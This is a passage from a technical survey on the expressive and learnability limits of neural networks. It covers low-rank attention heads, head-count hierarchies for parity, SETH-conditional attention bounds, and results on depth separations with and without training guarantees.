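To cover ranks close to d, Amsel and colleagues use a different target, the biased nearest-neighbour function, which picks the candidate xᵢ that minimises ‖xᵢ − y‖² + bᵢ for fixed numbers bᵢ. One full-rank head computes this function exactly if its scores include the bᵢ and a hard maximum replaces the softmax. For heads of rank r, they prove that some biases b₁ and b₂ make the loss exceed 1/20 unless the number of heads times the largest norm of an output matrix is exponential in d − r. Even at r = 0.99d, this product must be exponential in d for large enough d.

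In this theorem the candidates lie on a sphere of radius d², and y is a standard Gaussian vector. A loss of 1/20 is small compared with the candidates' squared length, d⁴, so the result concerns the high-accuracy regime. The theorem also leaves open whether a moderate number of heads with very large output weights could succeed, although Amsel and colleagues conjecture that the condition on the weights is unnecessary.

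With two candidates, the biased target is a step function of ⟨x₁ − x₂, y⟩, and the biases set where the step falls. The proof sums polynomially many steps at different places to form a rapidly oscillating periodic function. Any rank-r head has exponentially small correlation with that function. If a modest layer could approximate each step, the layers together could approximate the sum with only polynomially more heads. The small correlations rule this out, so at least one step must be hard for a modest layer to approximate, though the proof doesn't show which.

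The conference version of the paper, Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2025), *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers*, removes the scaling by making the sum itself the target. The target is now a sum of 2d² + 1 biased nearest-neighbour functions with alternating signs, and the candidates have length 1 again. A full-rank layer with 2d² + 2 heads approximates it to any accuracy. A rank-r layer has a loss above 1/40 unless the number of heads or the size of the output weights is exponential in d − r. This target is less natural, but earlier results imply that a single nearest-neighbour function could not have given so strong a separation at constant error.

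### What a second layer changes

All of these bounds are for one attention layer. Amsel and colleagues show that, when there are two candidates, the bounds no longer hold if a second layer is added, even with heads of rank 1.

A random rank-1 head that outputs one of the two candidates is right with probability 1/2 plus a margin of order 1/√d, so the majority vote of many such heads is right with high probability. The votes are hard to count because the layer passes on only a sum of vectors that mixes the two candidates. Amsel and colleagues therefore append a two-dimensional label to each input. The labels add up separately from the vectors, which records the count, and the second layer uses the winning label to look up the full vector. For large d, a two-layer network of this kind reaches loss ε with order d³/ε² heads.

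That is polynomial but still large. At d = 64 and ε = 0.1, d³/ε² is about 26 million, before any constant factor. A single layer of rank-1 heads needs on the order of d^(1/(4ε)) heads, which grows faster than d³ only when ε is below 1/12. At larger ε, the two results do not show that adding a second layer reduces the number of heads needed.

The construction handles two candidates, whereas the full-rank head handles any number. Extending the vote to N candidates seems to need a network that grows at least in proportion to N. Amsel and colleagues conjecture (Conjecture 8) that no fixed-size transformer with rank below d approximates the nearest-neighbour function for every N, however many layers it has. If they are right, depth cannot make up for low rank on long sequences; if not, rank matters much less in real transformers than the one-layer theorem suggests. The 2025 version still lists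 the conjecture as open, and no proof or refutation appears to have followed.

### Trained transformers

Amsel and colleagues also trained PyTorch transformers with feed-forward layers, skip connections and normalisation. The inputs were 16 independent random points on the unit sphere in 64 dimensions. The target for each point was the point farthest from it, since every point is its own nearest neighbour. Each run used 100,000 batches of 256 fresh samples, and they reported the best of five runs for most settings.

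With one layer, full-rank heads learned the target accurately, but low-rank heads did not, even with 128 heads of rank 32. The full-rank solution was close to the one in the proof. KQᵀ was nearly −cI, with c above 1,000, and the minus sign makes the head select the farthest point instead of the nearest.

Low-rank models improved with more layers, but the best of them did no better than the worst full-rank model, which had one layer and one head. That low-rank model had five layers, again with 128 heads of rank 32 in each, and by Amsel and colleagues' count it had 80 times as many attention weights as the full-rank model. They set aside the five-layer models of standard size, which seemed hard to optimise.

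The one-layer results agree with the lower bound but go beyond it, since the theorem covers only two candidates and implies little at half rank. There is no lower bound for models with several layers, so when a low-rank one fails, good weights may not exist, or training may have failed to find them. The trouble with the standard five-layer models shows that the second explanation is a real possibility on this task.

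Other runs make it more likely that representation is at least part of the problem. Appending labels to the inputs did not help one-layer low-rank models but greatly helped three-layer ones, as the voting construction would suggest. With two layers, low-rank models became less accurate as the number of points grew, while full-rank models remained accurate, as Conjecture 8 predicts.

A similar threshold appears in a better-known task, in-context linear regression, where a transformer reads examples (x, ⟨w, x⟩) with an unknown vector w and has to predict ⟨w, x⟩ for a new x. The 2025 version of the paper repeated an influential experiment on this task, originally run with eight heads, and got much better accuracy from fewer, larger heads with the same number of parameters. Kuang, Amsel and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices*,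 trained six-layer transformers with eight heads of various sizes. The models failed unless each head's rank was nearly as large as the dimension of x. They then replaced KQᵀ with a structured matrix that has high rank but few free parameters. One family of these matrices has full-rank D × D members with on the order of D^(3/2) parameters instead of D². On this task, attention with structured matrices beat standard attention at every compute budget they tried.

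### Tasks that need more heads

These results don't show that large heads are better in general. Amsel and colleagues note that engineers often replace the weight matrices of trained transformers with low-rank ones without losing accuracy. There are also theorems in the opposite direction, which show that for some tasks no single head is large enough.

*Two (narrow) Heads Are Better than (an Arbitrarily Wide) One* (Tesfaye, Kujawa and colleagues, 2026) studies a task of selecting endpoints in a directed graph. One attention layer with a single head cannot solve the task on any graph that contains a cycle, whatever the head's width and numerical precision. Two heads can solve it with a constant embedding dimension. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) extends this to an exact hierarchy, in which one attention layer with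 k heads can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1 bits, whatever its dimension and precision.

In their proof, a head's contribution to the final score is a fraction s/t, where t > 0 is the sum in the softmax denominator. Both s and t are sums of terms that each depend on at most one input bit. The layer's score is a sum of k such fractions, and multiplying it by all k denominators doesn't change its sign. The result is a sum of products of k factors, so each product depends on at most k of the k + 1 bits. They then multiply this result by +1 on inputs with even parity and by −1 on inputs with odd parity, and add over all inputs. Each product contributes zero to the total, because flipping a bit it doesn't depend on reverses the parity sign but leaves the product unchanged. But if the layer computed parity correctly, the signed values for the different inputs would all have the same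 sign or be zero, and some would be non-zero, so the total could not be zero.

Unlike the nearest-neighbour theorem, this is a worst-case result. A layer with too few heads must give the wrong answer on at least one input. Under the uniform distribution, this only guarantees an error rate of at least 1/2^(k+1).

The number of attention heads needed to compute a Boolean function varies widely. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact minimum for functions that depend only on how many of the inputs are 1. It equals the number of times the output changes as that count rises from 0 to n. Parity therefore needs n heads because its output changes at every step, while majority needs only one because its output changes once. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol found the theorem in a run of about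 nine and a half hours, and the proof is machine-checked in Lean. Rajaraman and colleagues show that almost all Boolean functions of n bits need a number of heads at least of order 2ⁿ/n².

Unlike these models, those in *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* (Yu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) have a feed-forward network after the attention layer. The tasks combine the results of D separate searches through a sequence, such as adding its largest and smallest entries (D = 2). With D heads, each head can handle one search, and the number of parameters needed for error ε grows as a power of 1/ε whose exponent doesn't depend on the sequence length T. With fewer heads of fixed size, the exponent grows in proportion to T. A single large head can be enough, however, if its embedding dimension is at least T times that of one input, because it can then pass the whole sequence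 to the feed-forward network, which computes the answer. As in the parity theorem, the error is the worst case over inputs, and the lower bound also assumes a limit on the size of the weights.

A different argument for many small heads concerns storage capacity. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) studies how many fixed relations between items, such as "item 5 attends to item 12", a layer can hold when there are far more items than embedding dimensions. The item vectors then overlap, so the relations stored in one head interfere with each other. Splitting a fixed total key dimension Hr among more heads reduces this interference and lets the layer recover more relations, even if every item attends to only one other. Adler's experiments show the same effect in a full transformer block with frozen GPT-2 embeddings.

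This does not contradict the nearest-neighbour theorem, because the inputs differ. Adler's items form a finite list, and a short random code can tell them apart. Amsel and colleagues draw points from the entire sphere, where every direction counts equally, so any projection to fewer dimensions loses something the target needs. Word embeddings look more like Adler's case, at least on the input side. *Leaner Transformers* (Saratchandran, Teney and Lucey, 2025) reports practical evidence that also favours using more heads. Extra heads improved the numerical conditioning of the attention block, which allowed models to use less depth and 30–50% fewer parameters at equal accuracy on image and language benchmarks. A lower bound for low-rank heads is therefore strong evidence about tasks that resemble a search among unstructured high-dimensional vectors, but weak evidence about language.

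### Bounds that relied on a refuted hypothesis

Like the depth separations, the theorems above on rank and head count assume no complexity conjecture. Results on the time it takes to compute attention do assume one, although people sometimes cite both kinds of result together as limits of transformers.

Standard attention compares every pair of tokens, so its running time grows as the square of the sequence length n. In *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard*, Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) argue that no algorithm running in time n^(2−q), for any fixed q > 0, can approximate attention on all inputs with an additive error below 1/2 when the values lie between 0 and 1. Always answering 1/2 already achieves an error of 1/2. They convert a fast attention algorithm into a fast way of finding close pairs of binary vectors, which would contradict the strong exponential time hypothesis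 (SETH). Under SETH, for every ε > 0 there is a k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT, the version of 3-SAT with k variables per clause, in time 2^((1−ε)m) on m variables.

The 3-SAT algorithm of October 2026 refuted the exponential time hypothesis and therefore also SETH, which implies it. A month earlier, Haverbeck and colleagues had written that essentially all previous lower bounds for attention were conditional on SETH, citing Alman and Song (2023), Duman Keles and colleagues (2023) and Gupta and colleagues (2026). All of these bounds, including their own, assumed a hypothesis that has now been refuted, although fast attention may still be impossible.

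*On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (Saha, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is only partly affected. It shows that computing L layers of H heads takes about as long as computing all LH heads one by one. For small embedding dimensions, the proof assumes either SETH or the 3-OV hypothesis. Under the 3-OV hypothesis, if we have n binary vectors of length proportional to log n, finding three with no coordinate where all three are 1 takes time close to n³. This hypothesis follows from SETH but could be true without it, so this part of the result now depends on 3-OV alone. When the embedding dimension is as large as the sequence length, the bound needs neither hypothesis. It holds for arithmetic circuits with exponentials and logarithms, as long as multiplying two n × n matrices takes more than about n² operations.

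Even a task modelled on these conjectures can have an unconditional bound if the theorem is about representation. Opazo (2026), in *Three Tokens Force Exponential Feature Rank in Nonnegative Kernel Attention*, considers a form of attention that replaces the exponential of each score with an inner product of feature vectors, so its running time grows only linearly with sequence length. Given tokens of m bits, the task is to output the smallest number of 1s that a token shares with any token in the sequence. One feature is enough for two tokens, but with three, a single head needs exponentially many features in m to keep its error below 1/2 on every input, and at least 32,768 when m = 168. Softmax attention solves the task with m-dimensional keys and queries. The task comes from the orthogonal vectors problem, but Opazo's proof uses only the form of the architecture, so the refutation of SETH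 does not affect it.

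## The view that approximation does not decide what is learned

People who hold the second view accept the theorems behind a depth separation but doubt that the deeper network will ever learn the target. Malach and colleagues argue that essentially no target is both efficiently learnable and impossible for shallow networks to approximate even slightly. If they are right, the most extreme depth separations cannot explain why deep networks do better in practice.

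### A conjecture from fractals

The idea goes back to *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019), which studies deciding whether a point lies in a fractal. The simplest case is the Cantor set, which is built by removing the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. After n rounds there are 2ⁿ intervals of length 3^(−n). Half of the examples are positive and come from these intervals, and the rest are negative and come from the gaps. A network of depth 2n + 1 and width 10 can classify every point correctly, because each block of layers folds the two copies of the pattern onto each other and the next block processes both at once. A much shallower network needs a width exponential in the ratio of n to its depth.

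Whether a shallow network can be fairly accurate depends on where the negative examples lie. A network that detects only the wide gaps from the first rounds is usually right if most negative examples lie in those gaps, but it does no better than chance if they all lie in the narrowest gaps. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz describe this with an approximation curve P(j), the accuracy of a classifier that labels only the gaps from the first j rounds as negative. The curve rises from 1/2 at j = 0 to 1 at j = n.

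They then prove that the curve limits the gradient at the start of training. For a randomly initialised network of depth t and width k, with probability at least 1 − δ, no entry of the population gradient exceeds 5(P(j) − 1/2), for any j < n above log(4tk²/δ)/log(3/2). With depth 10, width 100 and δ = 0.01, j must be above about 43. If the first 44 rounds of gaps contain no negative examples, the gradient is exactly zero and gradient descent never changes the weights.

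The intervals that remain after 44 rounds have a total length of (2/3)⁴⁴, about two parts in a hundred million, so a unit is unlikely to change slope inside any of them. If none does, the network is affine on each interval. The positive and negative examples in an interval have the same average position, so their contributions to the gradient then cancel.

On these Cantor distributions, gradient descent therefore fails on deep networks whenever shallower networks have an error exponentially close to 1/2. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured that the same holds for every distribution. In their experiments, networks of depth 5 learned a two-dimensional Cantor fractal almost perfectly when the negative examples were spread evenly over the rounds, and did far worse when most of them lay in the finest gaps. On the Sierpinski triangle, however, the spread of the negative examples made no difference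 once the network was wide enough. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz suggest that the five-round triangle was too easy.

### Weak approximation

The 2021 paper makes "even slightly" precise. Its targets take the values ±1, and it uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − f(x)g(x)), where f is the target and g is the network. Predicting zero everywhere gives a loss of 1. A sequence of network classes weakly approximates a sequence of targets f₁, f₂, … if the smallest loss that the nth class achieves on fₙ is at most 1 − 1/q(n) for some polynomial q. Here n may be the input dimension or the depth of the network that computes the target. For example, classes whose smallest loss is 0.99 for every n still weakly approximate their targets.

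Square loss leads to nearly the same notion. If f takes the values ±1, the best multiple of a network h has a population square loss of

1 − (E[h(x)f(x)])² / E[h(x)²].

A network class fails to weakly approximate f in square loss when every network in it has negligible correlation with f relative to the network's own norm. The lower bound on population square loss is then almost as large as the loss of the zero prediction.

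### Why gradient descent barely moves

Malach and colleagues' main theorem (Theorem 7) says that gradient descent cannot learn a target, at any depth, if very wide depth-3 networks cannot weakly approximate it. Its conditions are:

- The inputs are uniform on the unit cube [0, 1]^d, where d stays fixed as n grows, and the target satisfies |fₙ| ≤ C.
- Every depth-3 ReLU network of width up to α(n)^d · 2d has a hinge loss of at least 1 − 1/α(n), where α grows faster than any polynomial.
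- The trained model g has p weights, with p polynomial in n. Within a distance of 1/n from the starting weights, its output changes at most L times as fast as the weights. Its derivative with respect to each weight is at most L in size and, as a function of the input x, changes at rate at most L.
- Training is exact gradient descent on the population hinge loss, with a polynomial number of steps and a polynomial step size.

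Xavier initialisation, a standard random scheme that scales weights according to layer width, meets the third condition with L of about 1.1d if the width exceeds the square of the depth. The theorem requires a differentiable activation, so it does not cover training a deep ReLU network.

The proof starts from the form of the gradient. As long as f(x)g(x) is below 1, the hinge loss is 1 − f(x)g(x), and its derivative with respect to the weight θᵢ is −E[f(x) ∂g(x)/∂θᵢ]. Each entry of the gradient is thus a correlation between the target and a function of x that belongs to the network. (The published proof uses this formula throughout, which tacitly assumes that the outputs stay in the range where it holds.)

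By assumption, ∂g/∂θᵢ changes slowly with x, so a depth-3 network can approximate it. If we divide the cube into α^d cells of side 1/α, the derivative varies by at most L√d/α within each cell. A ReLU network can compute a bump that equals 1 on nearly all of one cell and 0 outside it, using 2d units in the first hidden layer and one in the second. The approximation is the sum of these bumps, each multiplied by the derivative's value in its cell. Computing it takes a width of α^d · 2d, which is where the width in the theorem comes from.

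The hypothesis now says that this depth-3 network has almost no correlation with f. Since ∂g/∂θᵢ is close to it, ∂g/∂θᵢ has almost none either, and including the approximation error the correlation is at most 7LC√d/α. A gradient with p such entries has length at most √p times that. After T steps of size η the weights have moved by at most ηT√p · 7LC√d/α, and the loss has changed by at most

7ηT L²C²√(dp) / α(n).

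The published bound has T² and a larger constant. In both versions, the numerator is polynomial in n and the denominator grows faster than any polynomial, so the loss after training is almost the same as at the start.

The depth-3 network in this argument stands in for any function that varies slowly with the input, and it is never trained. The derivatives of a newly initialised network of any depth are functions of this kind.

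The width condition is very hard to meet except in low dimension. In ten dimensions, with α equal to a million, the hypothesis requires a lower bound for depth-3 networks of width 2 × 10⁶¹. Malach and colleagues point out that a target satisfying the condition must change at a rate exponential in d. The restriction to exact gradients also matters. Malach and colleagues show how to allow added noise, but Abbe and Sandon proved in 2020 that stochastic gradient descent on single examples can simulate any polynomial-time learning algorithm. A general impossibility theorem for that method would therefore need an unproved assumption about computational hardness.

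The theorem uses hinge loss, but a similar argument works for square loss. Suppose the network outputs zero everywhere at the start and the steps are small enough that the loss never rises. Let c be the largest correlation between f and any derivative ∂g/∂θᵢ near the starting weights. Within distance ρ of those weights, |E[gf]| ≤ √p·cρ. The loss, E[f²] − 2E[gf] + E[g²], cannot exceed its starting value E[f²], so E[g²] ≤ 2√p·cρ. Both terms of the gradient, 2E[g ∂g/∂θᵢ] and −2E[f ∂g/∂θᵢ], are then tiny. The weights therefore hardly move in polynomially many steps, and the population square loss stays above E[f²] − 2√p·cρ.

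### Telgarsky's sawtooth

The best-known target that meets the theorem's conditions comes from Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*. Write σ for the ReLU and let

m(z) = σ(2σ(z) − 4σ(z − 1/2)).

The function m rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on the interval from 0 to 1. Applying m to its own output gives two such peaks, because m(z) covers the whole interval twice. Each further application doubles the number of peaks, so n applications give a sawtooth with 2^(n−1) peaks and 2ⁿ straight pieces, and need only 2n layers of at most two units. The target fₙ is +1 where the sawtooth is above 1/2 and −1 elsewhere. After a small shift, fₙ alternates in sign on 2ⁿ intervals of equal length.

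A shallow network cannot alternate that often. As a function of one input, a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each unit in the next layer can add at most one breakpoint inside each existing piece, so a hidden layer of width k multiplies the number of pieces by at most k + 1. A network with l such layers has at most (k + 1)^l pieces, a bound that grows polynomially with width but exponentially with depth.

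To turn the count into a lower bound on the loss, first clip the network's output to the range from −1 to 1, which cannot increase its square loss on a target with values ±1. Within one straight piece the clipped output only rises or only falls. The +1 and −1 intervals then nearly cancel, and the piece adds at most 2/2ⁿ to the correlation with fₙ. With P pieces in total,

population square loss ≥ 1 − 4P/2ⁿ.

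For n = 40, a depth-3 network of width 10,000 has at most about 10⁸ pieces, so its loss is at least 0.9996, compared with 1 for the zero prediction. A network with 80 layers of at most two units gets the sign right everywhere.

Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, proved a more general version. There is a target computed with 2k³ + 8 layers on which every network with at most k layers and 2^k units, including convolutional networks with max-pooling, has a mean absolute error of at least 1/64 and therefore a square loss of at least 1/4096. Malach and colleagues strengthened the conclusion for their ±1 version by showing that networks of polynomial width and depth up to √n cannot even weakly approximate fₙ. Their theorem implies that gradient descent cannot learn fₙ with a deep network either.

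For one-dimensional inputs, a direct calculation shows why. Moving x by 2^(−n) takes it from a +1 interval to a −1 interval but changes ∂g/∂θᵢ by at most L/2ⁿ, so the two contributions to the gradient almost cancel, and the correlation is at most L/2^(n+1). With n = 40, L = 1.1 and a network of depth 80 and width 6,500 (about 3.3 billion weights), the whole gradient has length at most 3 × 10⁻⁸. After 100,000 steps of size 1, the hinge loss has fallen by at most about 0.003, although this architecture is large enough to represent the target. Rescaling the gradient to a fixed length would help in exact arithmetic, but Malach and colleagues note that at realistic precision such a small gradient is virtually zero.

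The same calculation also limits what the example shows. Rapid oscillation makes both the shallow network and gradient descent fail, but neither failure causes the other. The shallow network fails because it has too few pieces, and gradient descent fails because the deep network's derivatives are too smooth at the start of training.

### Statistical queries and parity

Malach and colleagues prove a second result for a much broader set of algorithms, called statistical query algorithms. Such an algorithm chooses a function q(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and receives the average of q(x, f(x)) over the data distribution, with an error of at most τ, the tolerance. It never sees individual examples. Gradient descent with limited precision is a statistical query algorithm, because every entry of the gradient is such an average. An algorithm is efficient if it makes polynomially many queries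 and 1/τ is polynomial.

For a given family of targets and input distribution, some efficient statistical query algorithm does slightly better than the zero prediction if and only if some kernel class of polynomial size weakly approximates the family. A kernel class here is the set of linear combinations of a fixed list of features, with a limit on the coefficients. Both conditions depend on the largest number of targets in the family that are almost uncorrelated with one another. If this number is polynomial, those targets can serve as the features, since every other target must correlate with one of them. If it is larger than any polynomial, no short list of features can weakly approximate all of the targets, and no short list of queries is enough to do better than the zero prediction on all of them.

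Parity is the standard case. The 2ⁿ parities on n coordinates are uncorrelated under uniform inputs. Because y is ±1, any query can be written as q(x, y) = a(x) + y·b(x). For the parity χ_S of a set S, the query's average is E[a(x)] + E[b(x)χ_S(x)]. The squares of the second terms, summed over all 2ⁿ sets S, equal E[b(x)²], which is at most 1, so at most 1/τ² of these terms can exceed τ in size. For all other sets, the answer E[a(x)] is within the tolerance τ, and it does not depend on S.

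Each query rules out at most 1/τ² parities. With n = 50 and τ = 0.001, that is a million out of about 10¹⁵, so identifying the right one takes around a billion queries. Gaussian elimination avoids this limit because it works with individual examples.

Depth-2 networks can represent parities, but parities are hard to learn with gradient descent. Approximation by a shallow network is therefore not enough for learning, even in the settings where Malach and colleagues show that it is necessary.

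The equivalence implies less about architecture than the word "kernel" may suggest. Any feature is allowed, and the proof uses members of the target family, which may be very deep functions, as the features. A family with only one target is learnable by an algorithm that always outputs that target. To connect statistical queries with depth, Malach and colleagues conjecture that if depth-2 networks of polynomial width cannot approximate a sufficiently rich family, then no statistical query algorithm can learn it. They support this with one family, in which the input is a pair of bit strings and each target is the parity of the number of positions, within a hidden set, where both strings have a 1. Depth-3 networks of polynomial size can compute each target, but depth-2 networks cannot weakly approximate it when the hidden set is large, and no efficient statistical query algorithm learns the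 family.

### How much of the first view survives

None of this weakens a lower bound for a shallow network, and no training method will make a small depth-3 network compute the sawtooth. But under the second view, a separation doesn't imply that depth has a practical advantage. A shallow network has no good weights for the sawtooth, and gradient descent doesn't find the ones that a deep network has. Zhao therefore describes the value of Telgarsky's theorem as conceptual.

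Many separations fall outside the argument because the weaker architecture does reach a weak approximation. Malach and colleagues acknowledge this for Eldan and Shamir's radial target and Daniely's target, both of which depth-2 networks seem to approximate weakly. They left open whether deeper networks can learn such targets to any accuracy. *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (Safran and Lee, 2021) soon showed that they can when the target is the indicator function of a ball. The nearest-neighbour target for attention, which full-rank transformers learned, also falls outside the argument, since small heads can capture its degree-1 part.

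Depth-2 networks of polynomial width with bounded units cannot even weakly approximate the Gaussian target of Bortolotto and colleagues, because almost none of its mean square lies in degrees below d. Theorem 7 does not apply to this target, since it requires that depth-3 networks fail to approximate the target and they approximate this one well, which leaves only the unproved conjecture about depth 2 as relevant.

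### Later results

The equivalence with kernels depends on a fixed input distribution. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021) gives two examples, under other conditions, where gradient descent achieves a smaller square loss than a kernel. The first concerns the tangent kernel, which uses the derivatives of a model at its starting weights as fixed features. A model with two parameters reaches any desired loss after a single gradient step, while its tangent kernel does no better than the null prediction. In the second example, the input distribution varies along with the target, and the inputs can reveal information about the target that is hard to learn from the labels. Gradient descent reaches a small loss in this case, but no kernel of polynomial size beats the null prediction by more than an exponentially small amount.

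Two papers from 2026 use a similar correlation condition to prove that deep networks can learn. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) studies sequences generated by a grammar with several levels, where the label is the symbol at the top. When the grammar has suitable parameters, a deep convolutional network trained one layer at a time learns the label from a number of examples polynomial in the sequence length. One condition is that the label correlates with the lower-level parts of the structure, which gives early layers something to learn before later layers are useful. The paper presents its conditions as sufficient for learning and does not claim that the correlation is necessary.

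*Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (Ren, Wang and Lee, 2026) is the closest test of the second view. Its target function takes d inputs equal to ±1, with d a power of two, and is a weighted sum of log₂ d levels. The first level is x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + …, the second is x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈ + …, and the last is the product of all d coordinates. The weights are chosen so that each level contributes equally to the target's mean square, which is 1. A network with about log₂ d layers learns the target efficiently when trained one layer at a time, because each level consists of products of terms from the level before. For large d, networks of any constant depth and polynomial width have a population square loss of at least 1/16, under conditions on their activations and weights.

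Deep networks provably learn this target, and shallow ones provably cannot approximate it well. This is still consistent with the view of Malach and colleagues, because a shallow network can approximate the target weakly. For inputs of ±1, x₁x₂ = |x₁ + x₂| − 1, so a depth-2 network with d ReLU units can compute the whole first level. The network's loss is then 1 − 1/log₂ d, or 0.9 at d = 1,024, which is only slightly below 1 but enough for weak approximation. The deep network also starts by learning the first level.

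The lower bound is heavily asymptotic. For networks with two hidden layers, the theorem requires the spectral norm of each weight matrix (the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector) to be less than d^(1/4096), where d is the input dimension. A norm of 2 is allowed only if d exceeds 2⁴⁰⁹⁶.

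## The view that a separation needs a training guarantee

The third view accepts the lower bound and takes the doubt about training seriously. On this view, a theorem about what one architecture cannot approximate shows an advantage of another only if a stated training method provably brings the other to a small loss on the same target. Safran and Lee require that the weaker architecture be unable to approximate the target efficiently, and that the stronger one learn it by a first-order method such as gradient descent, with polynomial network size, sample size and running time. They exclude algorithms that simply output a known good network, because these would not explain why depth helps in practice.

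Theorems of this kind can exist because the argument of Malach and colleagues does not cover targets that the smaller class approximates weakly but not well. All four targets below are of this sort. For three of them, the network first learns a part that the smaller class could also represent, then uses that part to learn the rest.

### Balls, with a fixed hidden layer

Safran and Lee's target equals 1 inside a ball of radius λ around the origin and 0 outside it, with λ between 1 and 2. Their stronger network has r hidden units with the error function as activation, a smooth step from −1 to 1. A clipped ReLU then limits the weighted sum of these units to between 0 and 1. (No weights follow the clipping, so this is not quite a depth-3 network.) The hidden weights are random and fixed, and gradient descent trains only the r output weights.

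Clipping makes the target easy to represent, because the weighted sum only has to be at least 1 inside the ball and at most 0 outside it for the clipped output to be an exact indicator. Safran and Lee show that with enough random units, some choice of output weights meets these conditions for all but a small fraction of the examples. The loss is not convex in the output weights and may have exponentially many poor local minima, so they also prove that gradient descent from a standard random start avoids these minima.

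They prove two lower bounds for depth-2 networks, each with its own data distribution. The first distribution mixes a narrow Gaussian with a heavy-tailed distribution like the one Eldan and Shamir used. For some ball radius, every depth-2 network of less than exponential width has a population square loss of at least c/d⁴, whatever algorithm trained it. The proof builds on Eldan and Shamir's target, which consists of about d² thin shells. Each shell is the difference of two balls, so if these networks could approximate every ball very accurately, they could also approximate the target. But their error on the target is at least a constant. Dividing that error among d² shells gives about 1/d² for each, and squaring gives the 1/d⁴. The proof does not identify the hard radius, but the separation still holds because the training guarantee covers every radius between 1 and 2.

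At d = 100 the bound is 10⁻⁸ times an unspecified constant, and Safran and Lee acknowledge that a slightly larger loss might be good enough in practice. Their other lower bound therefore concerns a larger loss, 1/400, for inputs that are the sum of two independent random unit vectors. It applies only to gradient descent with a smooth activation, a stable step size and starting weights of polynomial size. A depth-2 network could perhaps approximate the ball with exponentially large weights, but gradient descent with a stable step size needs exponentially many steps to reach them.

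The theorem's lower bound on gradient descent's running time depends on the target loss ε. For any fixed ε below 1/400, the bound is only a power of d, with an exponent proportional to 1/√ε. It becomes exponential in d when ε shrinks as fast as 1/d². The stronger network needs time polynomial in both d and 1/ε, so there is a separation, but it appears only as ε shrinks.

A rough calculation shows that a depth-2 network can achieve weak approximation by a wide margin. A ball of radius √2 contains half of the inputs from this second distribution, so the best constant has a loss of 0.25. A depth-2 network can approximate ‖x‖² as a sum of d ridge functions, and the best linear function of ‖x‖² has a loss of about 0.09 in high dimension.

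The training guarantee is polynomial but far from practical. For every input dimension, it requires a width of at least 12,000⁴, about 2 × 10¹⁶, and a sample larger than the cube of the width. That width is already larger than the Gaussian depth separation requires of a depth-2 network at d = 200. Safran and Lee did not try to reduce the constants.

### Learning a quadratic feature

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks*, criticise the ball result on two grounds. The architecture is tailored to the target, and the explicit sample requirement is about d³⁶. Their own depth-3 network has two ordinary hidden layers, and the inputs are uniform on a sphere of radius √d. In suitable coordinates the target is

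f(x) = max(0, z) − c₀, with z = (2/√d)(x₁x_(d/2+1) + x₂x_(d/2+2) + … + x_(d/2)x_d),

where c₀ makes the mean zero. The network is not told the coordinates, so it has to discover the quadratic form z from the data.

Training has two stages, each with its own sample of n examples. The first-layer weights are random and never change. The second-layer weights start at zero and take a single gradient step. The algorithm then redraws the second-layer biases at random and trains only the output weights.

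The single step is enough to find z. Write h(x) for the vector of first-layer outputs. The network's output is zero at the start, so the step moves each second-layer unit's weights in the direction of E[f(x)h(x)], up to sign. On a new input x′, every unit that moved therefore computes a multiple of the same quantity,

φ(x′) = E[f(x) ⟨h(x), h(x′)⟩].

This averages the target over the data, giving more weight to inputs whose random first-layer features are similar to those of x′. On the sphere, the averaging multiplies the degree-k part of the target by a factor of order d^(−k). The target is even and has mean zero, so its lowest-degree part has degree 2, and for large d that part is nearly proportional to z. The random biases then place the bends of the ReLUs at different values of φ, and the output weights fit a function of this one variable.

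A depth-2 network can also represent z, as a weighted sum of d squares. In high dimension z is approximately Gaussian with variance 2, so the target's variance is about 0.68, and the multiple z/2 alone reduces the loss to about 0.18. A depth-2 network has trouble only with what remains, |z|/2 minus its mean. To reach a loss of ε, its width or its largest weight must be at least

C₁ exp(C₂ log(dε)/√ε),

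provided ε lies between a multiple of 1/d² and a constant. The depth-3 network learns z first and then needs only one more nonlinearity to obtain |z|.

After training, the depth-3 network has a loss of at most a constant times

d⁴/n + √(d/n) + d^(−1/6).

More data does not reduce the last term. If the constant is 1, this term falls below 0.18 only when d exceeds about 28,000. Below that dimension, the guarantee does not show that the trained depth-3 network beats a depth-2 network that computes z/2. At d = 28,000, d⁴ examples means about 6 × 10¹⁷ examples.

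To match a loss of d^(−1/6), a depth-2 network needs a width or a weight that grows faster than any polynomial in d. This growth is slow at first because the exponent contains d^(1/12), which doubles only when d grows by a factor of 4,096. The result clearly improves on d³⁶ examples but, like the Gaussian depth separation, it compares the two architectures reliably only in very high dimension.

### Token selection: training reduced to two numbers

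The first two results compare depths. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) instead compares a transformer with fully connected networks, and its proof follows the trained weights from the first step to the last. The input consists of T tokens, each a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, and a random set y of q positions. The target is the average of the tokens at those positions. A fully connected network with fewer than Td first-layer units cannot make its loss on this task arbitrarily small.

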